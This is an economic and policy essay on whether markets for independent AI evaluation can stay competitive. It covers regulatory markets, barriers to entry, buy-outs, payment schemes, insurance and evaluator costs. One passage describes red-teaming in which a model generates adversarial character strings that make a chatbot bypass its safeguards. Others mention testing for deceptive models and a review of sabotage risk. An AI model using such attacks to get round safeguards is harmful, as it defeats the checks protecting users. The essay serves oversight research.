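# Barriers to Entry and Buy-outs in Markets for AI Evaluation, and How Governments Can Keep Them Open

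## The proposed market for AI evaluation and why entry matters to it

AI evaluation is the testing of artificial intelligence systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and the assessment of how well their developers manage risks. Developers do much of this work themselves. An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that does it, such as a nonprofit, a start-up or a branch of a consulting firm. Since 2019 several scholars and lawmakers have proposed that governments license these organisations and let them compete for clients. Supporters expect much of the benefit to come from competition, so that benefit depends on whether new evaluators can enter the market and whether large ones would buy them.

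### What evaluators do and who pays them

A capability test measures what a system can do, such as whether a language model can give a novice useful help in growing a pathogen. Other tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users. In red-teaming, testers attack the system to find inputs that defeat its safeguards. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a version in which testers train a second model to write strings of apparently meaningless characters that, when added to a question, can make a chatbot bypass its safeguards.

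Evaluators can also examine the company. Large developers publish risk frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. An outsider can check whether the framework is sound and whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, did something close to this when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's Claude models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts that review among the first real audits of AI developers, and finds that evaluators have paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk.

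The customer today is usually the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that the developer usually either invites an evaluator in or commissions and pays for the work. The developer controls the terms in both cases. *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls evaluation under contract "second-party" work and counts an evaluator as a third party only if it has no such tie. Developers have also kept the decision whether to hire anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% on outside replication of its tests, because the company undertook to work with third parties only where it judged deeper testing warranted, and only "when available and feasible". Most evaluators have no more access to a model than an ordinary user does. *Embedded Evaluators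 are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation firm Apollo Research, adds that until recently outside tests often took place on the finished model, shortly before release.

Funding for evaluators and their access to AI companies both grew in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that by mid-October the company had begun to give METR employee-like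 access too.

An evaluator is independent if it can report an unwelcome result without losing income, access or its owners' support. Rules can deal with income and ownership fairly directly. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks that developers neither own nor govern the evaluators they let in, that the two have no other significant business together, and that no payment depend on the findings. Access is harder to protect because developers decide who sees their models and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe those models risk losing access to them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the Forum's fuller rulebook cannot deal with developers' control over access at all, because an evaluator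 who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

### The regulatory market

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield 2020), first circulated in December 2019. Their 2026 article restates it at length. Clark now works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a scheme would regulate. In a regulatory market, the developer still pays for the examination but no longer decides whether to be examined or what the examination must establish.

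The government first states the result it wants and leaves the method open. The result may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle. Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as their example for the most capable general-purpose models. A licensing agency might require red-teaming good enough to give high confidence that a model does not help non-state actors produce listed toxins. A panel of experts would judge what counts as high confidence and raise the standard as the field learned more. The government would announce in advance when it planned to license the first red-teaming companies and when every developer of such models would need a contract with one.

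Private organisations, for-profit or not, then apply for licences, and each has to show that its own methods achieve the required result. The government licenses several, and every developer must hire one but may switch to another. Hadfield and Clark expect developers to choose on cost and efficiency, since the licence is supposed to guarantee that all licensees meet the public goal. They call each licensee a private regulator. Its contract and licence together let it demand data, impose requirements and collect fines, as well as write reports.

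The government's remaining job is to regulate the private regulators. It can audit samples of their work, or attack a system that one of them has approved to see whether the safeguards hold. If a regulator fails these tests, the government puts conditions on its licence, then suspends or revokes it. Hadfield and Clark expect this arrangement to save government resources, because officials would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators when they might otherwise have to oversee a thousand companies.

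Nobody has yet built all of this for AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, a summary of a 2024 workshop of 33 experts, lists licensing systems, insurance and government expertise among the things still to be developed. The closest equivalent in the United States is the independent verification organisation, a licensed or approved private evaluator. A few states have passed laws on these organisations since the spring of 2026, but most of these laws do not require developers to hire one.

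Medical devices offer a closer parallel. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, private auditors inspect manufacturers, and regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit report and check the auditors. Clark and Hadfield report that participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, with 14 auditing organisations recognised or on probation. They call the match imperfect because the participating governments set the standards and may prescribe methods in detail. Still, the program shows that governments can supervise competing private auditors across borders. In 2019 Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say how well the audits worked.

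### What competition is supposed to do

Hadfield and Clark want competition mainly because it would attract investment in tools for overseeing AI. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on these tools, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies will ever take the financial risks that new technology needs. A compulsory market gives private investors a reason to take them, because a firm that finds a cheaper or more reliable way to meet the government's goal can win clients with it. They expect much of the talent to come from AI companies. In the 2019 paper, they imagine OpenAI's own safety team leaving to form a start-up, proving its tools to governments and then selling them to developers. Their argument depends on entry, since the better methods come from new firms or from existing firms that fear new competitors.

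Competition is also needed to make the threat of revoking an evaluator's licence believable. Suppose one evaluator serves four of the five leading developers and does its work badly. If nobody else can take on those clients, revoking its licence stops four companies from releasing anything, and officials who foresee that will probably tolerate the bad work. Clark and Hadfield draw this lesson from credit rating in the United States, where ten agencies had official approval when they wrote, but Moody's and S&P dominated. So many financial rules relied on the ratings that a threat to withdraw approval was not very believable. Rivals with spare capacity would make such a threat easier to carry out. They would also have a commercial reason to expose a competitor that was cheating.

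The proposed market works only if officials can tell good evaluation from bad. Clark and Hadfield concede that without strong oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards.

### The worry about entry and buy-outs

Both versions of the proposal list ways competition might fail, but neither list includes buy-outs. The listed risks are that there are too few developers to keep several regulators in business, that one regulator grows too large, that changing regulators costs too much, and that the regulators collude. Hadfield and Clark suggest addressing these risks with antitrust law, limits on market share and rules that make switching cheaper.

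In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) see two attractions in a regulatory market, its independence from industry and the pressure it creates to find cheaper ways of evaluating advanced systems. Both "seem less likely", they write, if barriers to entry are high or if larger regulators have a motive to buy smaller ones. They suggest that governments could offer incentives to new entrants, and they call for research on other ways to keep the market competitive. They also ask whether start-ups in this market could avoid being bought by the AI companies themselves.

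Bova and colleagues make this point in their discussion, and it is not a result of their model. The model compares ways for a government to pay private regulators, and it fixes the number of regulators at fifty, with no entry, exit or buy-outs. The paper therefore does not estimate how high a barrier would have to be to do damage, or how often buy-outs would happen. It also does not explain how costly entry would weaken independence. One possible route is that if only firms with a developer's money behind them, or with other services to sell to developers, can afford to start, the evaluators in the market will be the ones with most to lose from an unwelcome finding. But barriers could also protect independence, because an evaluator with no rivals need not fear losing a client to a more lenient one.

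### What counts as a barrier

Bova and colleagues also leave "barriers to entry" undefined, and economists have long disagreed about what the term means. Joe Bain, in *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), defined a barrier as whatever lets established firms keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. George Stigler, in *The Organization of Industry* (1968), counted only costs that new firms must bear and established firms do not.

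An invented example shows the difference. Ten developers must each hire an evaluator, and each pays $2 million a year on top of the direct cost of the work. An evaluator can handle five clients at a time. To operate at all, it needs secure premises, specialist staff and a stock of unpublished test questions, which together cost $7 million a year, including a normal return on its capital. Two evaluators share the market. Each takes in $10 million, spends $7 million and keeps $3 million in excess profit. A third evaluator that won an equal share of the clients would take in about $6.7 million and lose money, so it doesn't enter, and the first two keep their excess profits. Bain would call the $7 million a barrier, but Stigler would not, because the two existing evaluators pay it too.

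Clients may also face a switching cost, which is what they lose in money, time or disclosed secrets when they change evaluator. A developer that has let one evaluator's staff watch its models in training, for example, must reveal the same secrets to a second evaluator if it switches. The newcomer has to compensate the developer for that, perhaps with a lower fee. The established evaluators did not have to offer this compensation because their clients had no previous evaluator to leave, so the switching cost is a barrier to entry on Stigler's definition as well as Bain's.

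The choice of definition matters for policy. A government that follows Stigler will look for unequal treatment and try to remove it, for instance with the data portability rules that Clark and Hadfield suggest. Under Bain's definition, it might have reason to act even where every firm faces the same costs, perhaps by sharing the cost of the secure premises. The worry about AI evaluators mostly fits Bain's definition, because if the third firm stays out, developers have only two evaluators to choose from, regardless of what each firm had to pay.

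### Why two evaluators might be enough, and why they might not

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982) that the threat of entry can discipline the firms in a market, however few there are. They called a market perfectly contestable if a newcomer can use the same methods as the established firms, compete for the same customers on equal terms, and leave without loss.

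Suppose that the market with ten developers were like that. A newcomer could rent premises, hire staff, and offer five developers the service for $1.6 million each. It would take in $8 million against costs of $7 million. If the established firms then cut their fees, it could give up the premises and leave with its profit. The two evaluators can prevent this only by charging no more than $1.4 million in the first place, which just covers their costs and leaves no excess profit, even though there are still only two of them.

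The argument fails once entry involves sunk costs, meaning money that a firm cannot recover when it leaves. An office lease or a rack of computers is a large expense but not necessarily a sunk one, because another firm can take it over. But a firm can recover little or none of what it spends on test questions for one kind of hazard, a licence application, or the months it takes to earn a developer's trust. Suppose $15 million of a newcomer's spending is sunk. It enters with a fee of $1.6 million, and the established evaluators drop their fees to little more than the direct cost of the work. They can afford to do this for a while, since their own sunk costs are gone whether or not they cut fees. The newcomer withdraws and loses the $15 million. A newcomer that expects this will not enter, and established firms that know this have no need to keep their fees down.

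In AI evaluation, the speed of entry matters as well as its cost. Baumol, Panzar and Willig were mainly concerned with prices and costs, but a licensing agency also needs another evaluator to take over the clients of one it has struck off. A firm outside the market could do this only if it could get a licence and build its tests before the developers had to halt their releases.

Sunk costs also connect the two halves of Bova and colleagues' remark. In a contestable market, a large evaluator gains little protection by buying a small rival, because another can enter the following year. If starting up requires millions that can't be recovered, the same purchase may remove the only competitor for a long time.

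## Three views on how many evaluators there should be

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to examine the most capable AI models before release. Proposals differ on how many outsiders there should be. Some would have governments license many evaluators and protect competition between them. Others would rely on a few evaluators, use public ones, or have someone other than the developer pay. A third view, from general economics, is that governments should leave buy-outs to ordinary merger law, because people found and fund small firms partly in the hope of selling them.

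### Many competing evaluators

Hadfield and Clark want several private regulators because nobody yet knows which methods of overseeing AI will work best, and investors could then fund several methods at once. With only one regulator, governments would have to choose a method before anyone had tried the others. Their most detailed example is a world market for checking that facial recognition treats different demographic groups alike. Of seven private regulators, three would audit the training data, three would run statistical tests on systems in use, and one would ask jury-like panels to judge test cases. One country might license all seven, while another might reject the jury method. Developers would pick a regulator licensed in the countries where they want to do business.

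A world market could also support more regulators than a national one, but this would not help if only two or three companies in the world built a given type of AI. Hadfield and Clark suggest addressing weak competition by limiting market share and making it cheaper to switch regulators, which may not be enough.

A limit on market share makes room for another evaluator but doesn't ensure that fees will cover its costs. In the earlier example, ten developers each pay $2 million a year above the direct cost of the work, and each evaluator has fixed costs of $7 million. If the government let no evaluator serve more than four developers, the market would need three evaluators. Their fixed costs would total $21 million, but the developers pay only $20 million. If the clients split four, three and three, this payment would have to rise to about $2.3 million per developer for the two smaller evaluators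 to cover their costs. Making it easier to switch evaluators also has a drawback, because it helps developers leave strict evaluators as well as careless ones.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows much from Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary for developers. Under his plan, a government commission licenses private bodies that publish safety and security standards, certify developers, and audit each certified developer once a year. A certified developer is protected from lawsuits over harm others cause by misusing its models, unless the developer has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

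Ball wants several of these bodies, partly because he thinks competition would stop the rules from growing more complex and expensive. He also expects them to specialize. One might serve start-ups that build agents on other companies' models, and another might serve developers who release their models for anyone to download. A small evaluator could then enter the market without first winning a leading developer as a client. Ball expects AI agents to let small teams do far more of this work than they can now, which would make entry even cheaper.

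His safeguard against leniency is a collective penalty. Suppose Companies A and B both pick the most lenient certifier, and one of B's models causes serious harm. The commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and A then loses its legal protection along with B. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, but it gives A a reason to avoid a lax certifier. It may also disadvantage new evaluators, because a developer whose protection depends on how its certifier treats other developers will probably prefer one with a long record. And a certifier that served most of the leading developers would be as hard to punish as the big credit rating agencies.

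When he wrote the paper, Ball was a fellow of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also calls for a competitive market of licensed organisations, and says they must test the models themselves with their own tools, not just check whether developers do what they claim. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, add that several organisations should compete over each claim, such as the claim that a model poses no biological risk. Otherwise, a country could have ten evaluators and no competition among them, if each were the only one able to test for its own kind of hazard.

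### Paying evaluators to be vigilant

Having many evaluators is of little use if none of them does the work well. Bova and colleagues built their model to find out which government payments would make good work profitable. In the model, a private regulator decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. If it does, it catches an unsafe developer with probability 0.6 in the main example, and if it doesn't, it catches nobody. Before any government payment, the investment loses money, since a high-quality regulator earns −1 and a low-quality one earns 0, in arbitrary units. Developers see which kind of regulator they face and then decide whether to take precautions.

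A flat payment to every regulator doesn't change which kind earns more, because both kinds collect it and the low-quality kind still earns 1 more. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two conditional payments. With a bounty, the government pays a regulator only when the regulator catches an unsafe developer. With what they call a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator in advance and takes the money back from any that turns out to have missed unsafe conduct. In their main example the payment is 1.2, and regulators earn the following.

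| What developers do | Bounty: high-quality regulator | Bounty: low-quality regulator | Withdrawable payment: high-quality regulator | Withdrawable payment: low-quality regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take precautions | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never take precautions | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Take precautions only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row describes developers who respond to scrutiny, the ones a regulator can hope to influence. Under the bounty, if a regulator invests in good tools, these developers see the tools and behave, so the regulator has paid for the investment but collects nothing. A bigger bounty would not help, because there would still be nobody to catch. Regulators learn to stop investing, and the developers go back to cutting corners.

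Under the withdrawable payment, the same regulator keeps its 1.2 and ends up with 0.2, while a low-quality regulator misses the unsafe conduct, loses the payment and ends up with 0. The payment therefore has to exceed 1, the profit a regulator gives up by doing the work well. It has to be slightly larger if low-quality regulators sometimes catch an unsafe developer by luck. In the model, a regulator keeps the payment only if it catches both of two competing developers. If a low-quality regulator has a 0.3 chance of catching each one, it keeps the payment 9% of the time, and the threshold rises from 1 to about 1.1.

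Even then, the quality of regulators rises and falls. Bova and colleagues simulate regulators and developers who copy whichever of their peers are doing best. Sometimes the developers drift into taking precautions regardless of who regulates them. The top row of the table then applies. A low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one earns 0.2, so regulators let their standards slip until unsafe conduct returns. The scheme also depends on the government being able to discover afterwards what a private regulator missed. And it puts the regulator's income at risk, which Bova and colleagues admit could discourage firms from taking part. A small new evaluator would presumably find that risk harder to bear than a large consulting firm.

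The model offers less support for a crowded market than its title suggests, because its result is about how to pay evaluators, not how many to have. Its 50 regulators never enter, leave or merge, and developers cannot choose among them. Bova and colleagues derive the threshold of 1 from a simpler game with a single regulator, so it would also apply to a monopoly.

Letting developers choose might well raise the threshold. Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to regulators who will judge them favourably. If a lenient regulator could charge 0.5 more than a strict one, the strict one would give up 1.5, and a payment of 1.2 would no longer be enough. But they also mention that some developers might pay extra for a prestigious regulator, which would narrow the gap.

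Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government regulator that always invests and detects unsafe conduct at the same rate. The government regulator deters more unsafe conduct, and every developer takes precautions wherever society is better off with them. But it also punishes developers when society would gain from faster, riskier work. Private regulators tend to stop investing in those cases because they would lose their payment. Bova and colleagues count this as a large advantage for the market, but they also find that over-regulation is no longer an important concern once the possible harm to outsiders is great enough. For the most dangerous systems, much of the market's advantage in the model therefore disappears if public staff can match private skill, which Hadfield and Clark doubt.

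### Fewer evaluators, or a different payer

Governments already do this kind of work themselves in some industries. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software, accounting and radio devices. They scored each on how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. They call the combination criticality. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and where a few companies dominated the industry. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in devising the tests, gathering the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

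Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure. A government should ask how critical an audit is and who has or could build the necessary staff, skills and access, then choose the auditor that fits. For AI, they assign tests that probe the inside of a model or involve dangerous knowledge, for instance about weapons, to public bodies or experts appointed by those bodies. Private firms under public supervision could audit how companies govern themselves, check most of their security, and run standard tests that need only an ordinary user's access. The small number of leading developers troubles Hadfield and Clark, but it helps here because a public body can handle a small number of audits. This division would also leave private evaluators with work that is probably cheaper to start, since much of it needs no access to secrets.

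The public side would need a lot of people. Stein and colleagues scaled the staffing of American regulators to an AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. This came to 100–200 people based on medical device regulation and 600–900 based on aviation, which they call rough first estimates. A more serious limitation is that the study records who does the auditing but doesn't measure how well it works. Aviation is one of its examples of heavy public involvement, yet Hadfield and Clark describe American aviation oversight before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as "grossly underfunded and inadequate".

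Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would put a single body in charge from the start. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have the federal government examine every covered developer itself. The government might later accredit private evaluators to supplement its work, but only it would impose binding consequences. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could become compulsory once they had proved effective. The leading AI companies would fund the body, as Fortune's *Google DeepMind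 CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported, though independent experts would sit on its board. Under either plan, a developer could not choose a more lenient examiner. But the body Hassabis proposes would depend on developers' money, and no rival could replace it if it did its work badly.

Fathom itself concedes part of the case against competition. It would make verification compulsory for catastrophic dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It wants more verification organisations for both, though it treats the choice between one organisation and several as open, and it accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better. It doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that a voluntary certificate is worth paying for only if customers, insurers and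 courts trust it, so a developer gains little from a certifier known to be lenient. When the law requires a certificate, any valid one will do, so developers have a reason to choose the one that is easiest to get.

Governments could also keep private examiners but change whose money is at stake. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from 2026, objects that under most current proposals developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, who would then have a financial reason to go easy on them. The essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has good reason to assess the risk accurately before it signs. Suppose it charges $10 million a year to cover losses of up to $500 million, believing that the chance of a full claim is 2% a year. If the true chance is 5%, it can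 expect to pay out $25 million a year and lose $15 million.

Insurers may have a reason to reduce risks as well as measure them. A post by LawAI, a legal research institute that also carries the essay on its website, uses fire insurance as an example. A fire-resistant house protects the houses around it, but its owner gets no reward for that and so spends too little on prevention. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood saves money on every house. This argument works best when one insurer covers most of the neighbourhood, so it favours a concentrated market, the opposite of what Hadfield and Clark want.

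The incentive has an upper limit, though. In the example, an accident that did $50 billion of damage would cost the insurer no more than one that did $500 million, so insurance gives the weakest protection against the disasters that worry governments most. Insurers also need to know what they are insuring. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that they cannot tell which models their clients run or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things. That criticism mostly concerns businesses that use AI, and a developer that had to buy cover might well give insurers more access. Hadfield and Freedman argue more generally that insurers cannot price AI risks until the law settles who is liable for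 them.

Even if insurers overcame all this, they would need to hire evaluators or build their own teams to test the models. Compulsory insurance would therefore change whose interests evaluators serve, but it wouldn't settle how many evaluators there should be. A common fund would also leave that question open. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading companies pool their money, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, providing the first instalment. Evaluators paid from the pool would depend on developers as a group rather than on any one of them.

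### Leaving buy-outs to merger law

Economists who study innovation have long argued that the prospect of a buy-out can bring firms into a market. Suppose a founder needs $4 million to develop a new test for biological hazards and has a one in four chance of succeeding. A working test would be worth $12 million to a small independent firm, so the expected return is $3 million, less than the cost, and nobody invests. A large evaluator could use the test for all its clients and would pay $20 million for it. That raises the expected return to $5 million, and the founder goes ahead. If the government had forbidden large evaluators to buy small ones, the founder would not have tried to develop the test. On this view, ordinary merger law is enough protection, because a competition authority can still block purchases that would seriously damage competition.

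In a footnote, Bova and colleagues consider how this argument applies to private regulators of AI. They accept that start-ups may innovate in the hope of a lucrative sale, and that firms may need to be large to pay for research. But they suspect that barriers to entry, and established firms' ability to survive without innovating, will matter more for private regulators. They base this suspicion on the case studies in Clark and Hadfield's 2019 paper, and their own model doesn't test it.

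The argument is awkward for supporters of a competitive market because it rests on one of their own premises. Hadfield and Clark want venture capital to pay for new ways of overseeing AI. Venture investors usually get their money back when a firm goes public or is bought, and few small evaluators are likely to go public. A strict ban on buy-outs would therefore deter some of the investment the market is supposed to attract.

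The large evaluator may be willing to pay $20 million because it can use the test on more clients. If that explains the extra $8 million, the sale spreads a good method. But the buyer may also be paying to stop the small firm from taking its clients, in which case it might shelve the test and keep its fees high. Merger law is meant to catch the second kind of purchase, though a competition authority would have to tell the two apart in advance. Merger law is less suited to protecting evaluators' independence. If an AI developer buys an evaluator, the authority might find little to object to because the developer isn't removing one of its own competitors, but the evaluator could no longer report freely on its new owner.

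### The questions in dispute

These views rest on different answers to four questions, and evidence could in principle settle each of them.

1. How much does it cost to become an AI evaluator, and how much of that money could a firm recover if it left? If small teams with AI agents can do the work, as Ball expects, new firms will keep arriving and a large evaluator gains little by buying one of them. If the work takes secure premises, cleared staff and years of earning trust, a handful of developers may support only one or two evaluators, and the case for a public body becomes stronger.

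2. Does competition make evaluators stricter or more lenient? Hadfield and Clark expect licences to guarantee quality, so that evaluators compete on cost alone. AI Frontiers expects evaluators to please the developers who pay them. Economic theory gives the critics some support: Roland Strausz argued in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2005) that a certifier with a monopoly has more to lose by selling a false certificate.

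3. Why would large evaluators buy small ones, and would testing methods improve or stagnate afterwards? The hope of a sale does encourage firms to enter and innovate in a model that Brett Hollenbeck published in *Horizontal Mergers and Innovation in Concentrated Industries* (2020), but his model concerns firms that sell products to consumers, and evaluators sell judgements about their own clients.

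4. When governments help new firms to enter, do those firms survive, stay independent and win work that matters? Bova and colleagues recommend incentives for entrants without examining any. If such help mostly produces firms that stay tiny or soon sell themselves to the leaders, a government that wants independent evaluation would do better to spend the money on its own staff.

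## What it costs to become an AI evaluator, and how many the market can support

A new AI evaluator needs computing power, test tasks, skilled staff, secure systems, insurance and some proof of competence. Published figures cover the costs of the first three fairly well, but there are hardly any for the rest. Whether an evaluator could recover the money if it left the market matters as much as the amount.

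### Running and building the tests

Many tests of advanced models now use agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with software tools. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models once through nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, for about $40,000. An agent that succeeds once may fail at the next attempt, so a careful evaluator repeats each test. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight passes would cost about $320,000. Running one agent once through PaperBench, a benchmark in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500.

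These costs rise as models improve, because evaluators have to set longer tasks. Many software benchmarks cap spending at $1–10 per task. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an AI worked for 19 days on one large task in its MirrorCode benchmark, at a cost of $2,600. For its public ranking, Epoch AI runs 30 tasks three times each. If every attempt cost $2,600, testing one model would cost $234,000, though most attempts are presumably much cheaper.

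An evaluator pays for computing as it goes and can stop, so computing is not a sunk cost. Established evaluators also get a lot of it free. In March 2026 a thief stole the digital key to one of METR's accounts and used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks. METR (2026) explains that the developer had donated the credits, and that METR failed to notice the theft partly because its own tests use so much computing. A newcomer without donated credits would have to find the money elsewhere.

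Test tasks are mostly a sunk cost, and evaluators have to keep replacing them. METR enlarged its main set of tasks from 170 to 228, but its *February 2026 progress report* described even the larger set as nearly exhausted, because the best models could already do most of the tasks. Security tests can cost far more per task. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request to build a harder version of a popular benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1–2 million, and they would lose much of their value as test material once they became public, because a model might have read about them.

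Some tests also need human baselines, or timings of skilled people doing the same tasks. METR pays these people $50–100 an hour plus bonuses of $25–150 an hour, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Timothy Lee calculates that one baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and adds that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. At the top of METR's range, including bonuses, the baseline would cost $40,000. METR has measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that it puts at eight hours or more, and has estimated the rest. An evaluator can reuse a baseline for every model it tests, but it can't sell the baseline if it closes, and better models require baselines for longer tasks.

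### Staff, security, insurance and accreditation

Staff are probably the largest expense. AVERI, a think tank that promotes audits of AI developers but doesn't carry them out, set out to raise $13 million for 14 staff over two years (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. An evaluator would also have to pay for computing and secure systems. Salaries are mostly recoverable in the sense that they end when staff leave, but they rise when the AI industry does well, because AI developers want to hire the same people. Elizabeth Barnes, who heads METR, says "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit.

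Security becomes a large expense once an evaluator handles unreleased models. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's output, and outside experts help test the defences. METR also checks job candidates' backgrounds and trains new staff with mock questioning. In May 2026 hackers probed METR's public systems, possibly seeking access to frontier models, the most capable ones. METR turned off nearly all of those systems while it investigated, and has since hired a security lead. An evaluator that closed could sell its laptops but could not recover the months it had spent designing its security system and getting it certified. Security will probably become more expensive, since more capable models are more valuable to thieves.

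Insurance is a recurring cost that is hard to predict, because nobody has settled who is liable if a system passes an evaluation and then causes harm. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says this open-ended liability discourages entry and gives insurers little basis for setting a price. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, wants policies designed for evaluators to replace the general professional cover they now have to use. Claims could still arrive years after a firm closes and stops paying premiums, and they would probably grow with the harm that models can do.

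Accreditation would be a sunk cost, but few evaluators can get it yet. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) judged the market too immature for a general scheme, although Britain's accreditation service was running a pilot for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. Cybersecurity gives an idea of the likely burden. According to the roadmap, one well-known certificate in that field took six months to a year on average, and many firms gave up because of the cost. AI evaluators would probably also have to renew their accreditation as testing methods changed. Still, accreditation might help newcomers overall. Brown would set it up before anything else, because clients can't tell which evaluators are competent. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) found similar support among 15 practitioners and experts, but they disagreed over who should run such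 a scheme, and some doubted that it would make evaluation much better.

### Barriers that money does not remove

An evaluator with enough money for all of this would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers get days with a model where they used to get weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. New evaluators could make that problem worse by sharing the same connection, unless developers provided more capacity.

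Dependence on access also affects what evaluators publish. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator with less standing would probably have to be even more careful.

A new evaluator struggles to get access to AI systems without a reputation, which is hard to build without that access. Fathom says that a very large company looking for an evaluator calls one of a handful of recognised names. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and each project makes the next easier to arrange. A newcomer could spend as much on tests and security and still lack such a record. Trust is also partly specific to each client. DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), for which British regulators interviewed evaluators,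 found that some place their own staff in clients' teams to get access to systems and data. Those staff learn how a client builds and stores its systems, which a rival would have to learn from scratch.

### Who supplies evaluation now

METR, the best-known nonprofit evaluator, is small. The charity database Impala puts its 2025 budget at $8.2 million and its revenue at $13.6 million. Donations provide most of its funding, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their free credits. Barnes once said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, but it now refuses these too. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress more broadly, received $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Funding on this scale is enough to run a good research group but may not be enough to examine every major release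 by every leading developer.

The start-ups include EquiStamp, BABL AI and Humane Intelligence. There are also private benchmarking firms, such as Artificial Analysis. *The Price of Progress* (2025) says these benchmarking firms emerged partly because academic groups can no longer afford to test many models. It adds that the firms publish only some of what they learn.

Larger companies are entering from neighbouring industries. Accenture's planned investment comes to at least $200 million a year, about 24 times METR's 2025 budget. The British Standards Institution tests algorithms and datasets, and the big inspection groups, such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, could follow. These companies already have insurance, trained auditors and long lists of clients from their other businesses. A start-up has to pay to acquire them, and this extra cost is a barrier to entry even on Stigler's narrow definition.

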